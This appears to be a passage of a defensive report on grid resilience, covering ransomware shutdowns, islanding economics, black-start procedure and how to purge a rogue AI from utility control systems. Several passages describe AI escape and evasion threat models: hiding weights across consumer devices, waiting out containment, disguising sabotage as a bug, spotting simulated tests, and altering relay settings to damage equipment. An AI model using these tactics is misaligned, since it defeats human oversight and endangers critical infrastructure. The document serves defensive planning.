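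Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, stopped its service altogether. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office system. The control centre's supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop so that the malware couldn't spread to the control network, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of it. The company's chief executive defended the decision in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), saying that nobody yet knew where the attack had started or how far it had gone.

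Colonial's staff got some local lines running manually within hours. They collected readings by hand along the route because they couldn't see the control system's data, and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. Full service began to return on the evening of 12 May, after about five and a half days. At the pipeline's usual rate of about 100 million gallons a day, the shutdown delayed some 550 million gallons of fuel, minus whatever the manual lines carried. Drivers on the East Coast panic-bought fuel, and many filling stations ran short.

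Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom, most of which the Justice Department later recovered (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*). Executives thought paying would be faster than bringing the whole pipeline back manually (Oil & Gas Journal, *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*). An operator attacked by an adversarial AI might not have the option of paying.

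Better preparation might have avoided much of the disruption. Colonial was still restarting financial systems in the week of 7 June, almost four weeks after fuel began to flow again, so it could evidently run the pipeline without them. With a tested isolation point between its office and control networks, it might have disconnected the office network and kept pumping. The US pipeline regulator later proposed $986,400 in penalties. MeriTalk reports that $846,300 of this was for failing to prepare adequately for a manual shutdown and restart.

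A week after the Colonial attack, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) contained ransomware by shutting down its entire network, which had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. A review by the consultancy PwC (2021) found that disconnecting removed the attackers' access but also immediately cut health workers off from all the IT systems that the HSE provided.

Staff went back to paper. Five radiotherapy centres stopped treating patients, and the HSE had to arrange urgent care in private hospitals. X-ray machines still worked, but doctors couldn't look up old images or send new ones to another hospital. According to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, some hospitals whose own computers were largely unharmed had trouble mainly because the HSE had cut them off from national systems.

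Decrypting all the servers and restoring 99% of applications took 130 days, even though the attackers released a decryption tool after a week. The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, not counting staff time, the costs of the independently run voluntary hospitals or any harm to patients. By June 2025 the HSE had invested about €102 million in cybersecurity in response, according to HSE (2025). An early estimate put the cost of all the improvements it needed at almost €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year. The €51 million is too low a figure to judge that spending against, because it leaves out much of the damage.

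Ireland's Department of Health was less badly affected than the HSE. Its network was connected to the HSE's, and the same attackers got in. The company that monitored the department's network warned it on 13 May, and the department blocked the worst of the attack. It still shut down some services, and its email was off for six days. Its direct costs were about €650,000. Before the attack, the department had sought bids for a monitoring service costing €61,000 over three years. The department is much smaller than the HSE, so their costs aren't directly comparable, but early detection allowed a smaller and shorter shutdown.

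### What an isolated grid needs from other sectors

A grid that has separated from its neighbours still depends on gas, water and telecoms companies, and they depend on it. In February 2021, severe cold disrupted so many gas wells, pipelines and gas-fired power stations in Texas that the state's grid came close to a total blackout. Operators can also accidentally cut off a power station's fuel when they shed load, because some gas pipeline compressors run on electricity.

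| Supply | What depends on it | How long an isolated grid could do without deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Gas-fired power stations | Often less than a day, unless they can burn stored oil |
| Coal | Coal-fired power stations | Until the stockpile runs out, which was 10 to 15 days for one unit in Ukraine |
| Diesel | Backup generators at hospitals, waterworks and phone masts | A few days at many sites, and 7 to 9 at some water systems |
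| Water | Cooling and steam at most thermal power stations | Depends on storage and on whether the station has its own river or well |
| Telecoms | Readings, commands and phone calls | Relays keep working, but operators lose sight of the grid at once |

Diesel may become the tightest limit when outages last for days. Many sites can store only a few days' supply, partly because environmental rules restrict tank size. Stockton has found no data on whether delivery fleets could supply every site at once, and doubts that they could. For example, a region with 600 generators running continuously on three-day tanks would need 200 deliveries a day, or 25 trucks if each can serve eight sites a day. With only ten trucks, it could keep 240 of the generators running. The trucks would also have to get through traffic jams where signals had failed.

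Rotating outages ease this problem because a generator that runs for 8 hours a day uses a third as much fuel as one that runs constantly. This is a strong reason to ration power early rather than risk a total blackout.

Telecoms matter more during network isolation because phone calls replace the data links. Phone masts need electricity too, so if operators cut power to the area around a mast whose backup has run out, they may lose contact with their own crews. Utilities therefore need to list the masts and exchanges they rely on among their protected customers, and to have radios that don't use the public network.

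Isolating the electricity sector does not protect these suppliers. If a gas company used the same vendor's AI as the utilities, its pipelines could fail while the power grid was running safely in isolation. Stockton quotes NERC as saying that the dependencies between electricity and other sectors "are not fully understood". A utility could start by asking its gas supplier how the supplier would operate with its own networks isolated, and whether operators in the two control rooms could agree on deliveries by phone.

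### Comparing the cost with the harm

The damage from a very large attack suggests how much isolation might be worth. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage, and that this would be roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

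Other estimates are higher. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack that left 93 million people in 15 states without power would cause $243 billion in losses, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact* (2015). Lloyd's included supply chain losses and long-term economic effects.

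The choice of price matters less when the same kind of loss is on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a region separates and sheds a share s of its demand for T days, in order to prevent a total blackout lasting B days. If each lost megawatt-hour does the same damage in both cases, the price cancels out, and separating is worthwhile when the probability of the blackout exceeds

s × T / B

A region that would have to shed 20% of its demand for a week to prevent a week-long blackout should isolate itself if it thinks the blackout is at least 20% likely. If it would only have to shed 5%, the threshold falls to 5%. If isolation lasts three weeks because nobody can tell whether the AI is gone, the region shedding 20% should isolate itself only if the blackout is at least 60% likely. These thresholds are too low in one respect, because they assume that isolation would prevent the blackout completely.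 But a total blackout does more damage per megawatt-hour than rationing, because it can reach the hospitals and waterworks that rationing protects, and this lowers the threshold.

The same region can estimate whether the ability to isolate itself is worth having. Suppose readiness costs €100 million a year, and the region makes one needless cut every ten years that lasts a day. A day of separation costs €480 million, so needless cuts add an average of €48 million a year. Blacking out all 10,000 megawatts for a week would cost €16.8 billion at €10,000 per megawatt-hour, while a week of separation would cost €3.4 billion, so a successful cut would save about €13.4 billion. The capability pays for itself if the yearly chance of a failure that would cause such a blackout is more than 148 / 13,400, or about 1.1%. If staff were slow to reconnect and each needless cut lasted a week, that threshold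 would rise to about 3.3%.

GovAI gives reasons to think that the largest attacks are unlikely. It finds no single technical obstacle to them, but an attacker would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, and the states best able to do so have to fear retaliation. It therefore considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly measures designed around it. It suggests that $10 billion attacks, which appear easier to carry out, may be more useful for setting thresholds.

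GovAI studied people misusing AI, however, and neither obstacle applies as strongly to an AI already running in many utilities through a shared vendor. Such an AI might easily coordinate its own copies, and the threat of retaliation might do little to deter it. This makes a very large failure more likely, but it also makes islanding less likely to help, because the AI may be on both sides of every tie line. Spending on isolation points and manual operation is easier to justify, since it costs less than new generation and also helps against smaller failures and ordinary ransomware.

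## Restarting, removing the AI and reconnecting

Isolation points and manual operation help only while part of the grid is still running. If an island collapses, or officials black out a region to stop an AI, operators have to restart the grid from nothing, perhaps with control systems they don't trust. They then have to remove the AI before they can safely reconnect the isolated parts.

### Starting a dead grid

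Operators begin a black start by opening breakers across the dead network. If the breakers stayed closed, the first generator to start would have to supply a whole city and would shut down at once. Operators then start a unit that needs no outside power, which according to Stockton is often a hydroelectric station or a small diesel generator. A hydroelectric station is suitable because its staff need only a battery or a small engine to open the gates that let water into the turbines.

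That unit energises a single route, called the cranking path, to the next power station. Long lines that carry little power raise the voltage, and excessive voltage brought down Spain's grid. Operators therefore prefer short lines and may connect a shunt reactor to hold the voltage down. When power reaches the second station, its staff start the pumps and fans one at a time, because a large motor can briefly draw five or more times its normal current.

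The young island also needs customers, since most steam turbines can't run steadily at very low output. Operators add them in small blocks. Suppose the island consists of one 50-megawatt hydro unit with 150 megawatt-seconds of stored energy. By the formula for islanding, a 5-megawatt block makes frequency start to fall at

50 × 5 / (2 × 150) ≈ 0.83 hertz per second

The governor can probably stop the fall in frequency from the first 5 megawatts of load by letting in more water. A 20-megawatt block would make the frequency start falling at 3.3 hertz per second and might shut the unit down, forcing the restart to begin again. Once the island has grown to twenty such units, a 100-megawatt block will affect its frequency only as much as the first 5 megawatts did.

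The size of a block is hard to predict. After hours without power, every refrigerator and heater on a street switches on at once, so demand can be double its usual level. On a sunny day, the street's solar panels may start generating a few minutes later, which shrinks the block or even turns it into a surplus.

### Joining two islands

Operators usually grow several islands at once and then join them. Before they close the breaker between two islands, the voltages on its two sides must nearly match in size, frequency and phase, so that they rise and fall together.

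If one island runs at 50 hertz and the other at 49.95, their phases drift apart by 18 degrees every second and line up again every 20 seconds. IEEE 1547-2018, an American standard for connecting small power sources, allows the largest units it covers to connect within 0.1 hertz, 3% of voltage and 10 degrees of phase. At that rate of drift, the phase difference stays within 10 degrees for about 1.1 seconds. The breaker takes a fraction of a second to close, so the operator has to trigger it slightly early.

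If the breaker closes when the islands are half a cycle apart, the voltage across it is twice the normal level, and the surge can wreck a generator's shaft or windings. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing its breaker out of phase. A synchronism-check relay normally prevents out-of-phase closing, but an AI that had changed the relay's settings could use a routine reconnection to do lasting damage.

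Researchers are trying to automate the procedure. In *Autonomous and Distributed Synchronization and Restoration of an Islanded Network of Microgrids* (2025), each microgrid restarts by itself, adjusts its voltage and frequency, and joins the others only when the connection logic detects that every condition is met. This could save time after a storm, but operators who distrust their software would do better with a synchroscope wired directly to both sides of the breaker. A synchroscope is a dial whose pointer turns with the phase difference between the two sides.

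### Spain and Portugal, 28–29 April 2025

The Iberian blackout interrupted 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Spain began its recovery with power from its neighbours and added black starts of its own, while Portugal had to begin without outside power. The table uses Spanish time and follows a chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), except for the count of islands, which comes from Power Peak Digest.

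| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both countries lose power |
| 12:44 | France energises a 400-kilovolt line into Spain |
| 13:04 | Morocco's link comes back |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro stations begin black starts |
| 13:35 | The eastern link from France comes back |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight black-start islands running |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations succeed after earlier failures |
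| 18:36 | A first line from Spain reaches Portugal |
| 21:35 | A second, larger line joins the two countries |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Power Magazine, citing the final investigation, reports that black start attempts failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and that operators had to bring power into those regions from neighbouring zones. Stockton, citing the same investigation, adds that Spanish operators repeatedly tried and failed to synchronise key power islands.

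Portugal had only two stations under contract to restart without outside power, Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro. According to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, operators built an island around each and at first added load in steps of about 5 megawatts. Starting the first station took more than three and a half hours. The line from Spain then let them work faster.

The investigators found several reasons for the delays. Phones failed at distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' systems kept working. Some black-start units were hard to start. Small solar and wind plants, which operators could not control or properly monitor, upset the balance of the new islands.

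Even so, the recovery was quick. The grid operator had every transmission substation live by 04:00 and had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). But it had working control systems, mostly undamaged equipment and two neighbouring grids with power to spare. If a region had disconnected because its operators suspected an AI in a neighbouring grid, they might have to refuse that help. If the AI was in their own control room, neighbouring operators might be unwilling to offer it. Without that help, the region would depend on the kind of black start that failed in six Spanish regions.

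Power Magazine lists the investigators' remedies, which include holding joint training and realistic black-start tests every three years and keeping at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't use public networks. All are voluntary. Twenty-four hours would have covered the Iberian recovery but might be much too short for a slower one.

### Texas and the untested American plan

Utilities have never used black start to restore power in the continental United States, according to Stockton. After the 2003 blackout, most of the Eastern Interconnection was still running, so operators could bring power in from the edges of the blacked-out area. Many customers had electricity again within hours, though more than two million in Michigan waited over 48 hours.

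Texas came close to needing a black start during the freeze of February 2021. On the 15th, frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected automatically to prevent damage. Operators stopped the fall by shedding load, which left millions of people without power in freezing weather.

Bill Magness, who ran the state's grid operator at the time, said "it could be weeks", possibly longer, before power returned across the state after a total blackout. Stockton expects the much larger Eastern and Western interconnections to take many more weeks.

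Spain needed less than a day, which is shorter than these estimates. The Texan estimate is still reasonable, because the cold that caused the crisis would have kept disabling the gas supply and power stations during the restart, and Texas has few links through which neighbours could help. Stockton's estimate for the larger grids is harder to assess because nobody has restarted one. Recovery from a clean failure in mild weather might take days, but an AI that kept knocking out the first small islands could delay the restart for as long as it had access.

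### Practising a restart under attack

The US Energy Department has practised for a restart under cyberattack in exercises called Liberty Eclipse. The 2016 exercise was a discussion among officials. In November 2018 the department joined DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for a hands-on exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island. Utility crews and security specialists had to restart an isolated grid and get power to a building that stood in for a critical customer, while a team of hackers tried to black it out again.

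DARPA used the exercise to test tools including an emergency communications network separate from the utilities' own and sensors that could show the true state of the grid when the control system might be reporting false data. Both would be useful against an AI. The exercise was easier than a real emergency in some ways, since the island is small, the specialists were already on site and everyone knew an attack was coming. The attackers were also humans working in 2018, who would have been far slower than current AI models.

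### Why restoring power does not restore control

Restoring power is much quicker than restoring the control system, as Ukraine's distribution companies found after the 2015 attack. A blackout turns computers off but doesn't erase them, so when electricity returns to a control room, its servers start up with whatever software they had before, which may include the AI.

Operators can use the blackout to cut off the AI before equipment restarts. Before a crew energises a substation, it can set the breakers to local control, unplug the modem and disconnect the data link. Control room staff can unplug suspect servers so that they don't restart automatically. Operators then run the first islands by phone and manual switching. This is slow, but the islands are small at that stage, and crews have to visit many of the substations anyway.

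Operators can also restore power last to data centres that may be running copies of the AI. This only helps if those sites have no generators of their own or have run out of fuel.

Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the AI from acting, from threat neutralisation, which gets rid of it. If officials lift containment before neutralising the AI, the danger returns at nearly its original level. In an accidental failure, neutralisation may be as simple as switching off the mechanism that let several AI systems coordinate. Gruetzemacher still recommends restarting equipment in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until staff verify that the fault is gone.

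An adversarial AI may have prepared for its removal. In Gruetzemacher's example, the AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among thousands of consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing their measures. When the program finds them, it reassembles the model and gives it a prompt written before the containment. The revived AI would run slowly but would have information about how the last attempt failed.

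A large model would be difficult to hide inside a utility. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, while a typical protective relay has only megabytes of memory, so staff can limit their search to the few machines big enough to hold it. The AI's changes are much harder to find, because a new relay setting, an extra account or a few lines of code could fit almost anywhere. If one of those changes lets the AI back in, it may not need to stay inside the utility.

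### Rebuilding from trusted copies

If staff find an AI in a SCADA server, it is safer to build a clean control system beside the old one, on new or fully erased machines, and move substations across one at a time. If they only deleted the AI's files and carried on, they would have to rely on a computer the AI had controlled to check what was left.

The clean system needs software from before the intrusion. A utility that knows the AI arrived on 1 March can use February's backup. Otherwise, it has to use an older backup and re-enter later changes by hand from paper records. An intrusion can go unnoticed for months, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models did, so a utility that keeps only three months of backups might not have a clean one.

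To check a copy, staff can calculate its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the hash they printed when they stored it. They need to do this on a computer that has never been connected to the suspect network. A match proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was stored, so the check won't detect a file that was already infected when the vendor supplied it.

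Erasing a disk also leaves the device's firmware, the built-in software that starts it, intact. For the few most important machines, buying replacements may be cheaper than proving that the old firmware is clean. Staff should copy the old disks and logs first so that they don't lose evidence the way the Polish heating plant did.

### Checking relays and controllers

A technician can test a relay by disconnecting it from the line, feeding it a measured current and checking that it trips within the time specified in the engineers' records, such as 0.3 seconds. This is a better test than reading out the relay's settings and comparing them with the records, because a relay with altered firmware could report the correct settings while using different ones.

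A utility with 40 substations and 20 relays in each would have to run that test on 800 relays, which would take ten crews 40 working days if each crew tested two relays a day. The four substations with tie lines have only 80 relays in total, which the same crews could test in four days, so it makes sense to begin there.

Even a relay that passes testing could contain code that activates only on a certain date or signal. Reloading the firmware from a trusted copy deals with this better than more testing, provided the technician does it through a port on the device and the old firmware can't interfere.

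### Replacing credentials

An AI that has been removed from a network can return with a stolen password. Staff therefore have to replace every credential it could have seen, including those of vendors, relays, mobile modems and programs that log in to one another automatically. They should do this after the rebuild and from clean machines, because the AI will also get any new passwords they type into an infected computer.

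Some credentials are easy to overlook. Active Directory signs its login tickets with a master key and still accepts the previous key after a change, so administrators have to change it twice. Certificates need replacing if the AI could have copied their private keys.

Nobody should need the old passwords after they are changed, so a login attempt with one is a strong sign that something has survived the removal. To detect these attempts, staff can leave the cancelled accounts visible but with no permissions, and set an alarm on them.

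### Reconnecting in stages

A cautious utility would restore one connection at a time, starting with those that offer the most benefit for the least risk. If trouble returned, staff would know which connection to suspect and could cut it again.

| Step | What the utility reconnects | What staff check before going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clean control room to rebuilt substations | Breaker positions on screen match what crews see |
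| 2 | Tie lines, with data links to neighbours still cut | Flows on directly wired meters match schedules agreed by phone |
| 3 | Outgoing readings, through a data diode | Only the expected data leaves |
| 4 | Links to neighbouring and regional control rooms | Traffic goes only to approved addresses |
| 5 | The office network | Nobody uses a cancelled password |
| 6 | Vendors' remote access and AI services | Vendors can show how they rebuilt their own systems |

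Operators reconnect tie lines early because these let regions share reserves without giving an AI a route between control rooms. If Northern's AI comes back, Southern can disconnect the lines again, so it should keep crews at those substations and leave automatic reclosing off until it trusts Northern. An infection that crossed a data link might force Southern to repeat its whole rebuild.

In a sector-level failure, the chance that some utility is still infected also grows with the number of utilities. If 40 utilities rebuild and each has a 95% chance of being clean, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. They should assume that at least one has missed something. Even if every company has worked carefully, they should not restore the old network, in which one infected utility could reach the rest. The vendor whose software spread the AI should probably reconnect last,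 starting with one volunteer utility.

### What could show that the AI is gone

Gruetzemacher leaves methods of verification outside the framework, and they are the hardest part of recovery. A quiet network is the most obvious evidence, but its value depends on what a surviving AI would do. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that something remains, and that it would reveal itself in any given week with a probability of 10%. After ten quiet weeks, the chance that it is still there falls to

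0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 8%

After twenty weeks the estimate falls to about 3%. But if the AI is waiting for the network to reconnect, there is almost no chance it will reveal itself during isolation, so the estimate stays at 20% however long the isolation lasts. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay hidden, which would tempt people to restore the infrastructure.

Staff could test for a hidden AI program by faking a reconnection. They would connect the control network to a sealed imitation of the outside world, including news that the emergency was over, and watch for a response. Any response from the program would reveal it. A lack of response would be weaker evidence, because a capable AI might recognise the imitation. AI models can misjudge whether their surroundings are real, as Anthropic's did when they treated real companies as part of a simulation, so the test might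 work on some systems, but staff should not rely on it.

Staff could also use a second AI to track down copies of the rogue one. Gruetzemacher considers Vermeer's idea of a "hunter-killer" AI more useful for neutralising a rogue AI than for containing it. The second AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so staff could end up with two systems they can't control. For a single utility, a narrower tool that compares files and settings with trusted copies seems much safer.

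The best evidence that the AI is gone comes from the rebuild, because that evidence doesn't depend on the AI's behaviour. If staff have replaced every device or reloaded it from a copy that predates the AI, changed every credential and traced every cable, there are few places where the AI could remain, whether or not it is trying to hide. An outside team should check a sample of this work. If the team finds even one altered relay that the staff had passed, the staff need to recheck the rest.

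Operators need less evidence to reconnect after an accidental failure than after one caused by an adversarial AI. If they can reproduce the runaway interaction in a simulator and show that it stops when they remove one component, they have good reason to reconnect without that component. They need to be confident that the failure was accidental, since an adversarial AI would benefit from making its actions look like a bug.

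Gruetzemacher describes two ways to be nearly certain that the AI is no longer a threat, which are to replace the network and computing infrastructure or to keep some containment in place indefinitely. Society is unlikely to accept either for the whole internet. A utility can do both on a small scale, by replacing a control room's servers and leaving a few links permanently disconnected. For example, after two months without its vendor's remote access, it may find that a monthly visit from an engineer is enough.
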